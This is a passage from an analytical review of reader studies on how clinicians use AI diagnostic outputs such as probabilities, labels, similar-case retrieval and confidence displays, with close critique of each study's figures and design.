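Agarwal and colleagues do not report checking whether the AI's probabilities were calibrated. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it would stay the same if every displayed probability were halved.

The probabilities displayed in design 1 were probably much too high by the panel's standard. A calibrated AI's average output equals the share of patients who have the finding. In the randomisation check, the AI's average output was about 31%, but the panel found airspace opacity in about 16% of the same cases and an abnormality of the heart or central chest in about 13%. The findings covered by the published average aren't specified, but none of the four listed beside it was present in more than 20% of cases.

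Inflated probabilities would not by themselves produce a low b, because Agarwal and colleagues estimated the evidence in each output from how often the panel found disease at that output, rather than treating a displayed 40% as a true 40%. The radiologists, though, saw only the displayed number. Before starting, they had to answer several questions correctly, including whether an output of 80% means that 80 of 100 cases have the finding. A radiologist who read an inflated 40% this way would raise her estimate too much. This could explain some of the harm from middling outputs even if radiologists made no mistake about overlap.

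So the experiment is good evidence that radiologists make poor use of an AI that ranks patients well, but weaker evidence that they discount calibrated probabilities, because the probabilities they saw may not have been calibrated.

### Possible reasons for the discount

In a survey at the end, 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice. Ratings like these are a poor guide to how much people rely on an AI, but they suggest that most of the radiologists had not dismissed it.

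The radiologists also showed little sign of misunderstanding the display. Agarwal and colleagues gave them written instructions, a video, charts of the AI's past accuracy and fifty example X-rays with the AI's output. When a language model classified the comments that 104 radiologists left on the tool, only 2 of the radiologists seemed confused by it.

Carelessness is a possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. In designs 1 and 3, Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accurate probabilities. On X-rays without a history, seeing the AI's probability moved radiologists with the offer 5.4 points closer to it, compared with 3.3 points for the others. A joint test of the bonus's effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), so this difference may be due to chance. The AI improved accuracy no more with the bonus than without it, so any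 extra attention the radiologists paid to the AI because of the bonus did not help them tell when to follow it.

Radiologists moved almost exactly as far toward the AI's probability when they had the patient's history as when they didn't, so the history was not the main reason they discounted the AI. It would have been a better justification for doing so, because it made them more accurate and the instructions had told them that the AI used only the X-ray.

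Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists on average lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. They therefore rejected the hypothesis that a radiologist always reports the higher of her own probability and the AI's. Fear of missing a disease might lead to that behavior in the extreme case, by making radiologists willing to raise an estimate but not to lower it.

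The experiments don't show whether the radiologists updated badly or updated well from a mistaken belief about the AI. If a radiologist underestimates how informative the AI's outputs are but responds sensibly to that belief, showing her the AI's record on her own patients should increase the weight she gives it. If she already knows the record and still moves too little toward the AI's probability, more facts about the AI won't help, and a designer would have to change the display or how the software combines her judgement with the AI's.

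Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the work instead. They used the AI's output for each X-ray to calculate whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI would do best, after accounting for the cost of the radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, when a missed finding is very harmful, the best rule assigns 51% of cases to a radiologist, who works without seeing the AI's output in most of them, and leaves the rest to the AI alone. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the rule would have assigned far more cases to radiologists with AI. The calculation assumes that radiologists keep using the output as they did in the experiment, so a display that changed their behaviour would also change the best division.

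### The panel, the washout and the age of the AI

The five experts on the panel can be wrong, and their errors could distort both b and the comparison between the AI and the radiologists, because the panel's answers determine who counts as accurate and how much evidence each AI output carries. Agarwal and colleagues defend the panel by arguing that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the consensus of several specialists, and that the FDA often accepts such panels. They also repeated the analysis with other standards.

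The finding that the AI beats most radiologists depends heavily on the choice of standard. If the standard is the average opinion of the other participants without AI, the AI beats only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. By that measure, seeing the AI's output makes radiologists less accurate, by 0.8 points if the standard comes from readings with the history and by 1.9 points if it comes from readings without it. But this standard has its own bias, because radiologists score better on it if they share their colleagues' habits. When Agarwal and colleagues used the panel's average probability without the 50% cut-off, the AI made radiologists about 0.6 points more accurate. They found no large average benefit with any of the standards they tried.

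Memory is a smaller concern. In design 2, radiologists might have remembered the AI's output from an earlier session and used it when reading without AI. Their unaided estimates would then already have moved toward the AI, and the measured effect of showing it would be too small. Agarwal and colleagues found no such movement among radiologists who had seen the output only in an earlier session. When only the first condition each radiologist met in designs 1 and 2 is counted, seeing the AI still brought them 4 points closer to it. In design 3, memory of the AI's output can't affect the unaided reading because the reading with AI always came second, but a second look might improve that later reading.

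CheXpert is also old. The network dates from 2019, four years before Agarwal and colleagues first issued their paper, and it works from images of only 320 by 320 pixels. A newer AI might give fewer middling probabilities and so do less harm. Radiologists might also give it more weight because of its better reputation. But CheXpert's weakness doesn't explain a low b, because b is measured against the evidence that CheXpert's outputs actually carried. Radiologists should move less in response to a weak AI, since its likelihood ratios are closer to 1, and the formula already allows for that.

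### Differences between radiologists

The weights are averages over radiologists who behaved differently. On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Based on a separate analysis of their data, Agarwal and colleagues note that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts which radiologists benefit from the AI.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined how well radiologists know their own accuracy, which this analysis had left out. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time but on average 98% confident has a gap of 8 points between confidence and accuracy, and may keep her own answer when she should defer to the AI. Martin used data from all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, and converted each probability to a yes or no at a 50% threshold. The radiologists agreed with the panel in 90.1% of judgements without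 the AI and 90.6% with it. Most of the findings are rare, so most of this agreement comes from correct "no" answers.

Analyses of who gains from AI can mistake bad luck for a lack of skill. If an analysis uses the same unaided readings to measure both a radiologist's skill and her improvement, an unlucky set makes her look unskilled and leaves more room for improvement. Martin avoided this by calculating each radiologist's accuracy and confidence gap from her other patients.

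Radiologists with lower accuracy gained more from the AI, and so did those with smaller confidence gaps. When the analysis included both traits, accuracy one standard deviation lower was associated with an extra gain of 0.69 percentage points, and a confidence gap one standard deviation smaller with an extra 0.49 points. Both are sizeable relative to the average gain of 0.52 points. Accuracy alone was a weaker predictor (p = 0.052), perhaps because more accurate radiologists also tended to have smaller gaps, so the two effects partly offset each other.

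The result for confidence is fragile. It held when Martin looked only at designs 2 and 3, but it lost statistical significance in readings with the clinical history, or when he measured calibration within ten bands of confidence instead of as one overall gap. Also, no one experimentally changed the radiologists' calibration, so the data can't show that teaching them how accurate they are would improve their use of AI.

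### Other clinicians and a yes/no display

Clinicians may not all use AI as poorly as these radiologists did. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi et al., 2022) studied endoscopists, who appeared to weigh advice more sensibly and followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This doesn't show whether they gave it enough weight, because someone who discounts all advice by the same proportion will also follow good advice more often than bad if she tends to be less sure of herself when she is wrong.

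Radiologists also discount AI advice when it comes without a probability. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked eight radiologists from the US and Europe to look for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. The AI gave a yes or no for each patient and, if yes, outlined the suspected tumour. Biopsies had confirmed the answer for every test case, so the study doesn't depend on an expert panel.

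In the first part, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases. After diagnosing each case alone, the radiologist saw the AI's answer and could revise the diagnosis. Radiologists were right in 63.2% of cases alone and 66.2% after seeing the AI's answer, while the AI was right in 69.3%. The average radiologist initially disagreed with the AI in 22.6 cases and changed the diagnosis in only 4.6 of them, or 20.4%.

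The published averages also allow a rough calculation of adoption and resistance. The AI must have been right in about 13.6 of the 22.6 disagreements, and the average radiologist adopted its answer in about 3.4 of these, so adoption was roughly 25%. She was right in the other 9 and gave up her answer in about 1.2, so resistance was roughly 87%. She chose fairly well when to change her answer, since about three in four changes were correct, but she changed it too seldom and gained only about half as much as she would have by always following the AI. Some of her gain may have come from taking a second look at every case rather than from the AI.

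Chen and colleagues then tested whether the radiologists simply didn't know how good the AI was. At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw a page showing her own accuracy in the first part, the AI's accuracy, and how many of her changes of mind had been right and how many wrong. She had to answer a question about these figures before reading 100 cases, this time with the AI's answer on the screen from the start.

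The radiologists' final diagnoses agreed with the AI's in 78.4% of cases, up from 75.5% before. On the 50 cases that appeared in both parts, however, their accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% in the first part and 70.0% for the AI alone. Across all 100 cases, they were right 35.3% of the time when they overruled the AI. The feedback and the earlier display of the AI's answer were introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects, and with eight radiologists it could have missed a modest improvement.

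This result is evidence against the idea that radiologists discount AI only because they don't know how accurate it is, since each of them had seen figures comparing the AI's accuracy with their own. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to a single scan, and a yes/no answer doesn't show which cases the AI is more likely to get right. A radiologist who knows that the AI is right about 70% of the time still has to decide whether it is wrong about this patient.

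## Reader studies comparing labels, class probabilities and similar cases

A list of probabilities or a set of past cases with known diagnoses might help a clinician judge whether the AI is wrong about a particular patient. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) compared these formats in one experiment. Every AI display used the same neural network, so the differences between displays can't be explained by one having a better AI.

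### Four kinds of support for a skin diagnosis

The readers looked at magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions and chose one of seven diagnoses. Three counted as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group of sun-related growths that includes actinic keratosis and very early skin cancer. The other four, including ordinary moles, were benign. The 302 readers came from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners.

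Readers worked online through batches of 28 images, four for each of seven diagnoses. They first diagnosed each image without support, then saw one of four kinds of support and could change their answer. Tschandl and colleagues randomised the kinds of support so that each covered the seven diagnoses evenly, and collected 13,428 ratings.

| Support | What the reader saw | Average time spent | Effect on accuracy |
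|---|---|---|---|
| Multiclass probabilities from the network | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Malignancy probability from the network | One percentage | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar cases found by the network | The four most similar past images of each diagnosis | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
| Multiclass probabilities from a crowd | The share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

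The second look at each image probably explains little of the 13-point gain in accuracy with multiclass probabilities, because readers also looked twice when they were shown the malignancy probability or similar cases, and their accuracy didn't improve. Percentages from a crowd of people also helped, which suggests that a percentage for each diagnosis is useful whatever its source.

The malignancy probability failed mainly because it didn't distinguish among the seven diagnoses readers had to choose from. A reader who sees "84% malignant" still has to choose among three malignant diagnoses, and one who sees "5% malignant" among four benign ones. Readers did respond to the number. When they switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis, they behaved on average as if their cut-off were below 25%, not 50%, which is sensible if missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. Tschandl and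 colleagues suggest that a malignancy probability may be useful for a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. Their study could not show that benefit because it scored readers on seven diagnoses.

### How readers used the seven percentages

Readers who changed their diagnosis almost always switched to the network's top diagnosis. When readers kept a diagnosis that differed from the network's top one, the network had usually ranked theirs second or third. Readers were also more likely to switch when the top diagnosis had a larger lead. For example, a reader who thinks a lesion is a mole would be more likely to switch to melanoma if the display gave melanoma 85% and mole 5% than if it gave them 45% and 35%.

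This is a reasonable way to use the numbers, because a network with two close candidates is more likely to have picked the wrong one. But it is only as reliable as the probabilities themselves. The network's last step makes the seven percentages add up to 100% but doesn't calibrate them, and Tschandl and colleagues report no check of calibration. The experiment therefore shows that readers respond to probabilities, but it can't show whether readers gave them the right weight.

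Readers switched to the skin network's top diagnosis in 685 of 1,313 disagreements, or 52%. In Chen and colleagues' study of a yes/no display for prostate cancer, radiologists changed their diagnosis in only 20% of disagreements. One possible reason is the display format. Another is that the skin network was much more accurate than its readers, whereas the prostate AI was only slightly better than the radiologists.

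The skin readers also seem to have chosen well when to switch to the network's answer. Each batch had equal numbers of all seven diagnoses, so a reader who always copied the network would have scored about 77.7%, its average success rate across the seven. The readers scored 77.0% while following the network in only about half of the disagreements, so in the disagreements where they kept their own answer, they must have been right about as often as the network was.

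Individual readers who saw the display were no more accurate than the network alone. But when Tschandl and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities with the votes of groups of three to five readers, the result was correct for 81.0% of images, compared with 76.9% for the network alone. The readers' opinions therefore contained information that the network lacked.

Confidence and experience changed how much readers gained. Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the reader gave it faster than her own average; they didn't ask readers how sure they were. Readers changed 14.7% of their confident answers and 37.5% of the others. The most experienced readers gained 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure and nothing when they were confident. The least experienced tended to accept output that contradicted them even when they were confident. Speed is a rough substitute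 for confidence, since people also answer quickly when an image is easy and there is little room to improve.

In a smaller test closer to clinical work, 11 doctors reconsidered 79 lesions they had earlier examined in person, without being told the patients were their own. When shown the network's probabilities, they switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, and didn't make this switch more often for malignant ones. Correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. No group reconsidered its cases without the probabilities, so some of the change may come from reconsidering the cases.

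The readers' accuracy rose most, by 31.5 points, for the group that includes actinic keratosis. Tschandl and colleagues examined heat maps and found that the network relied more on the surrounding skin for this diagnosis than for the others, probably because sun damage there is a clue. They then taught this clue to 189 medical students between two attempts at the same 25-image test, the second without AI. The students' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Seeing the images again minutes later is unlikely to explain this gain alone, because overall accuracy rose by only about 4 points.

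### What happened when the probabilities were false

Tschandl and colleagues also tested 155 readers with falsified probabilities. Where the network had given the correct diagnosis the highest probability, they rearranged the percentages so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the genuine probabilities and fell by 6.3 points with the falsified ones. Readers at every level of experience were susceptible to the falsified probabilities.

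Readers resisted much of the false advice. If they had accepted all of it, they would have got every one of those images wrong. But an ordinary network error often comes with a small lead, which gives readers reason to be careful, and the falsification removed this helpful cue. It could turn a correct output with a large lead into a wrong output with an equally large one. The result fairly represents an AI that is wrong and overconfident, for example on a kind of image it never saw in training, but may exaggerate the harm from the AI's everyday mistakes.

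Readers saw the falsified outputs only as multiclass probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether labels or similar cases would have made the same wrong answers easier to resist.

The main experiment also did not include a top-one label. Nearly all switches were to the top diagnosis, so the label alone, such as "melanoma", might have produced much of the gain. But readers also responded to the size of the top diagnosis's lead, which suggests that the percentages added something, perhaps by helping readers decide when to keep their own answer. Testing this would require a group of readers who saw the label without the percentages.

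### How an AI finds similar cases

The similar cases in this experiment came from the same network as the percentages. A network that classifies images first turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which summarises visual features such as colours, edges and textures. Its final step converts the embedding into probabilities. Similar-case retrieval skips that step and compares embeddings instead. One common measure is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is

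**similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The closer the arrows' directions, the closer the similarity is to 1. The software computes this similarity for every image in a database of images with known diagnoses and displays the highest-scoring ones, called the nearest neighbours.

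Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, measured how accurately the neighbours predict the diagnosis. They used embeddings of 2,048 numbers and counted each neighbour as a vote, so four melanomas among the five nearest images gave an 80% probability of melanoma. With 16 neighbours, the votes gave the correct diagnosis for 74.4%, 75.9% and 62.4% of the test images in three collections, compared with 73.1%, 70.8% and 64.5% for the same networks' ordinary probabilities.

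Retrieval also helps with diseases the network was not trained on. A network trained on three diagnoses can only output those three, but it can retrieve images of a fourth from a larger database. The 2018 study tested networks trained on three diagnoses on images covering eight. Retrieval from a database that included all eight roughly doubled a standard score for ranking the images correctly. Retraining the network on the new images worked even better.

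No clinicians took part in these measurements. The researchers, who had funding from a company that sells a retrieval-based teaching tool, expected a human reader to do much better than the vote count by picking out the most relevant neighbours. They also thought that if the neighbours looked unlike the reader's image, she would realise that the AI couldn't help with it.

The 2020 experiment didn't confirm the first expectation, and the layout is a likely reason. In 2018, the diagnosis came from counting how many of the nearest images had each disease. In 2020, the display always showed four images of each of the seven diagnoses, so counting couldn't favour any of them. Readers had to compare their image with all 28, perhaps on a phone, and decide which group looked closest, which was the same visual judgement they had just made without help. This comparison took more than three times as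 long as reading the percentages, and readers enlarged fewer images as they worked through more cases.

This result is evidence against one retrieval display, but other displays might keep more of the network's information. Tschandl and colleagues say that another version might help.

### Letting pathologists steer the search

An embedding mixes all the features of an image, and a clinician may care about only one of them. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built a search tool for pathologists, who diagnose cancer from tissue under a microscope. Pathologists they consulted wanted to tell the software which kind of similarity mattered, for instance the shape of one gland and not the inflammation around it. The tool, called SMILY, offered three ways to do this:

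- The pathologist crops the image, and the software searches with the cropped part alone.
- She marks some of the retrieved images as good examples, and the software searches with the average of their embeddings.
- She moves a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands, which matter in grading prostate cancer.

The slider uses a simple classifier trained on images that pathologists have labelled as showing fused glands or not. The classifier learns the direction in which embeddings change as glands become more fused. Moving the slider shifts the search point along that direction, and the software retrieves the images closest to the new point. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one learned from the full set.

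Twelve pathologists each graded six difficult prostate images, three with SMILY and three with a plain grid of similar images. On seven-point scales, they rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for the diagnosis (4.7 vs. 3.7) and SMILY as more capable (6.0 vs. 4.7). All twelve preferred it. Yet Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.55) or confidence. With only 36 readings per version, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The pathologists also graded no images without retrieval, so the study can't show whether either version improves on a pathologist working alone.

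The pathologists' comments suggest why clinicians may discount retrieved cases. When the cases had an unexpected diagnosis, the pathologists wondered whether the software had made a mistake or they had overlooked something. Some tested this by cropping out a feature they suspected of misleading the search and running it again. This might help a clinician recognise a bad output, but it might equally let her adjust the search until the retrieved cases match her diagnosis. Cai and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias, though they found no evidence that it made decisions worse.

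### Similar cases for lung CT

Some of the best results for retrieving similar cases come from CT scans of interstitial lung disease, a group of disorders that scar or inflame the lung and often look alike. In *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022) showed eight readers the three most similar scans, with their diagnoses, for each of 80 patients. Accuracy rose from 46.1% without retrieval to 60.9% with it. Agreement among the readers also rose, from 0.32 to 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

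This display showed the vote count that the skin display hid. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy*, all three retrieved scans had the correct diagnosis. Four readers who had been wrong switched to it, and three of the others became more confident. A reader who sees three matching diagnoses can accept that diagnosis without comparing any images. The display then works much like a top-one label, so the study can't show how much the images themselves contributed.

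Two features of the design may also have inflated the gain. The session with retrieval always came second, two weeks after the first. The database contained only four diseases, and every test patient had one of them. In AuntMinnie's example, some readers had first chosen smoking-related lung disease, which was not among the four. Readers could have learned which answers were possible from seeing the same few diagnoses repeatedly, and they would not get that hint from a hospital database.

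Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, tested retrieval under conditions closer to ordinary work. Eight radiologists each read 27 scans without the tool and, 9 to 15 months later, 27 different scans with the option of using it. They could use books and websites in both phases. The radiologist drew a box around part of the lung, and the software showed similar cases for the three most likely patterns, such as honeycombing. It also displayed a heat map of the pattern and a list of diseases that can cause it, with links to a reference site. The retrieved cases had no curated diagnoses, so the radiologist could not simply count how many cases had each diagnosis, as Choe's readers could.

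Röhrich and colleagues highlight a trend towards higher accuracy, from 34.7% to 42.2% (p = 0.083). They call this overall accuracy, but according to their detailed results, it covers only the cases in which the radiologist looked something up. The change over all cases was much smaller.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the radiologist looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 | 58.3% of 60 |
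| Accuracy when the radiologist looked something up | 34.7% of 95 | 42.2% of 154 |
| Accuracy over all cases | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points both in cases radiologists read unaided and in cases where they looked something up, but by less than 2 points overall. This can happen when cases move from one group to the other. With the tool, radiologists looked things up more often, probably in cases of medium difficulty that they would otherwise have read unaided. Those cases were harder than the rest of the unaided group and easier than the rest of the lookup group, so moving them raises both averages even if no diagnosis improves.

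The firmer result is that reading time fell by 31.3%, but the tool may not account for the whole reduction. The study estimated that radiologists saved 110 seconds per case when they looked something up, but still saved 39 seconds when they did not. By then they had about a year's more experience and already knew the study's routine.

Two smaller studies report large gains that are hard to attribute to the similar cases. *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021) tested three novices on 50 lung CTs. They were right in 18%, 28% and 44% of cases alone and in 84%, 82% and 90% with the tool, but the tool also included a textbook and let them narrow the list of diseases by clinical facts such as smoking. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025) reports accuracy of 53.6% when three readers had to use retrieval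 and 35.7% without it, a difference it describes only as a trend. Reading time fell from 104 to 54 seconds, but research time rose from 31 to 81 seconds, so the two still totaled 135 seconds.

In these studies, showing similar cases seems to help most when readers can easily read a diagnosis off the display. None of the studies reports how often readers gave up a correct diagnosis because the similar cases were misleading.

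### Large gains from a single format

Many reader studies compare a single display format with no AI. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested labels only, without probabilities or heat maps. Thirteen ear specialists and residents diagnosed 100 images of the eardrum, first alone and three months later with the AI's output. The AI sorted each image into one of three main categories (a perforated eardrum, fluid behind it, or neither) and labeled four further findings, such as a fungal infection, as present or absent.

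The AI got the main category right for 95 of the 100 images. The clinicians disagreed with it in 499 of their 1,300 first readings, and their second diagnosis matched the AI's in 79.2% of those. The published counts allow a close estimate of how often clinicians adopted correct advice (about 85%) and resisted wrong advice (about 70%). The second figure is based on fewer than 50 readings because the AI was rarely wrong.

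Clinicians also changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. In 33 readings, a clinician gave a correct answer, saw that the AI agreed, and then switched to a wrong one. Clinicians changed only 13 correct answers to wrong ones after the AI disagreed. Every clinician read without the AI first, so some of the 384 corrected errors may also reflect chance or what the residents learned in three months.

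In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested multiclass probabilities alone. They trained their AI, PanDerm, on more than two million skin images. In one experiment, 41 clinicians diagnosed lesions using the same benchmark and seven categories as the 2020 comparison. With PanDerm's probabilities, their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, close to PanDerm's 81%. The least skilled clinicians gained 17 percentage points and the most skilled gained 6.

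Clinicians can gain more when the AI is much better than they are, so comparing these gains directly could mislead readers about whether labels or probabilities work better. The table therefore also gives each gain as a share of the gap between the clinicians' unaided accuracy and the AI's. The AI accuracy for the 2020 experiment is the estimate for its balanced batches.

| Study and readers | Output shown | Readers alone | With AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
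|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues (2020), 302 readers | Multiclass probabilities | 63.6% | 77.0% | 77.7% | 95% |
| Yan and colleagues, 41 clinicians | Multiclass probabilities | 69% | 80% | 81% | 92% |
| Yi and colleagues, 5 senior residents | Labels | 65.0% | 93.8% | 95.0% | 96% |
| Yi and colleagues, 5 junior residents | Labels | 54.4% | 86.6% | 95.0% | 79% |
| Yi and colleagues, 3 professors | Labels | 78.7% | 89.7% | 95.0% | 67% |
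| Chen and colleagues, 8 radiologists | Yes/no, with suspected tumour outlined | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% | 49% |

Both groups that saw probabilities closed nearly all of the gap, but so did the senior residents, who saw labels. The professors saw the same labels for the same images and closed only two-thirds of the gap. The differences between rows could therefore be due to who the readers were and how far the AI outperformed them, even if the display format had no effect.

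Another experiment by Yan and colleagues shows how much results can vary with the same AI. They asked 37 dermatologists, general practitioners and other health workers to diagnose photographs covering 128 skin conditions. On a four-point scale for the leading diagnosis, the readers scored 2.83 alone and 3.08 with PanDerm, closing only about a third of the gap to PanDerm's own score of 3.6. Yan and colleagues see this as a healthy balance, suggesting that clinicians take up AI advice selectively and keep their independence. But on this task, the readers would have scored higher by copying the AI every time than they did by using its advice selectively.

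A study that uses only one display format can show that clinicians do better with a particular AI than without it. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would need to use the same AI and images and randomly assign readers to see only "melanoma", "melanoma 62%" or the percentages for all seven classes. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether showing the AI's confidence would have changed their clinicians' decisions, especially in borderline cases.

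## Reader studies of displayed confidence and prediction sets

Researchers have tested displays of the AI's confidence since the 1990s, when they began giving radiologists a computed likelihood that a breast lesion was malignant. In *Improving Breast Cancer Diagnosis with Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1999), Jiang and colleagues found that radiologists who saw this likelihood recommended more biopsies of malignant lesions and fewer of benign ones.

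Developers usually trained this software on collections with far more cancer than a clinic sees, so its figures were too high for the clinic. Horsch, Giger and Metz (2008), in *Prevalence Scaling*, used Bayes' rule to convert a likelihood from one prevalence to another:

**scaled odds = original odds × (odds of cancer in the reader's clinic ÷ odds of cancer in the training cases)**

Suppose half the training lesions were malignant and the software gives a new lesion a 60% probability of malignancy, or odds of 1.5. In a clinic where 20% of such lesions are malignant, the odds of cancer are 0.25, compared with 1 in the training cases. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.25 gives adjusted odds of 0.375, or a probability of 27%.

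A radiologist who compared the unscaled 60% with her usual 20% would take the software's evidence to be worth 1.79 units of log-odds, when it was worth only 0.41. Scaling can't correct a figure that is wrong for some other reason, such as overconfidence.

### Five numbers called confidence

Modern interfaces use the word "confidence" for several different quantities. The table gives invented values for the 60-year-old man with the hazy patch in his right lung.

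| Quantity | Where it comes from | Value for this X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Raw network score | The last step of the network, with no correction | Pneumonia 96% |
| Calibrated probability | The share of past patients with that raw score who had pneumonia | 70% |
| Spread across repeated models | Five copies of the network, trained from different random starting points | 52% to 88% |
| Error rate at a threshold | All past patients whom the software flagged for pneumonia | 45% of them did not have it |
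| Self-reported certainty | A language model's own statement of how sure it is | 9 out of 10 |

All five values could appear for the same patient without any error in the software. The raw score and the calibrated probability are the same output before and after correction. The spread shows how much the answer depends on chance in training, but five copies that have learned the same misleading clue will agree closely and all be wrong. The 45% covers everyone above the cut-off, including patients who barely reached it, so it is too low for a man well above it. The language model's "9" is text, generated in the same way as the rest of its answer.

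A clinician can't tell from the word "confidence" which of these she is looking at, and researchers don't always separate the terms either. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to its users, used "likelihood", "confidence" and "uncertainty" interchangeably to avoid confusing participants.

### Showing clinicians the AI's confidence

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images without the AI, then ten with the AI's label, and then three sets of ten with the label and a probability for each class. In the last two sets, the suspected tumour was also marked.

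When the highest probability was below 90%, clinicians agreed with the AI 0.19 points less on a five-point scale than when they saw only its label, and they took longer to decide. Probabilities of 90% or more did not significantly raise agreement or trust, although the abstract says that high confidence substantially increased trust. The displayed probability may not have caused the drop in agreement. Images for which the AI gives low probabilities are often difficult, and clinicians might have disagreed with it more on those images anyway. Every clinician also saw the displays in the same order, which may have affected the results.

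The abstract adds that high confidence led to overreliance and reduced accuracy, but this claim may be based on a misprint. The results give a significant fall in performance of 0.015 for high confidence (p = 0.020) and a larger but non-significant fall of 0.087 for low confidence (p = 0.675). Those figures would make the high-confidence estimate about 30 times as precise as the low-confidence one. If the two p-values are swapped, the estimates become about equally precise, as the corresponding estimates for trust, agreement and time are. The significant fall would then be for the low-confidence images, which may have been harder.

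Clinicians may also adopt little of the AI's uncertainty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians first had the AI's support without seeing its confidence, and later saw both its confidence and an explanation. In the first phase, they rated their own certainty at 7.54 on average when the AI was confident and 7.47 when it was unsure. In the later phase, the ratings were 7.82 and 7.69. So clinicians were more certain in the later phase even when they could see that the AI was unsure. The explanations may have caused this, since they were introduced together with the confidence display.

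In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast findings, radiologists said that a certainty of 70–80% together with a plausible heat map made them revise their first decision. In the 2020 comparison, readers of skin images switched diagnoses more often when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than the others.

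These results show that confidence can influence clinicians, but not that displaying it improves their decisions. A study of ten readers and 100 chest cases, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, found that readers made better use of a language model's suggestions when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82). That could happen even if the readers never saw the confidence, because suggestions made with high confidence may be right more often. AI output can also help without displaying a number. In a small single-centre study described on the Radiological Society of North America's page *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, radiologists detected significantly more lung nodules and masses with plain text output than with no AI.

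### Hiding or flagging unreliable output

Software can withhold a doubtful prediction instead of putting a low number on it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 hospital physicians, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Each physician assessed three patients alone and then six with AI scores for the three diseases. One randomised group saw every score. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that the researchers knew to be mostly wrong.

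For the diagnoses on which the AI was mostly wrong, physicians were right 66% of the time without it, 56% when they saw its scores and 64% when the software hid them. Hiding the scores thus seems to have prevented most of the drop in accuracy, but the margins of error were wide (46% to 66% with scores shown, 54% to 73% with scores hidden).

However, the physicians made different mistakes when the software deferred. Missed diagnoses rose by 18% and missed treatments by 35% compared with having no AI. Perhaps some physicians took the missing score as a hint that the AI had found nothing, especially with scores for the other diseases still on the screen. Designers therefore can't assume that physicians who see "the model defers to you" will decide as they would without AI. The result is also close to the best that hiding scores could achieve, because Jabbour and colleagues used the correct answers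 to choose which scores to withhold. Software in real use wouldn't have those answers, so it would leave more wrong scores on the screen.

A mammography study presented in December 2026 tested software that flagged doubtful results but still showed them. According to *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the software sorted mammograms into three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative and uncertain. In the uncertain zone, it advised radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, was 95% with the zones (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Among women whom the readers cleared, 94.6% were free of cancer with the zones, 71.1% with standard AI and 66.4% without AI.

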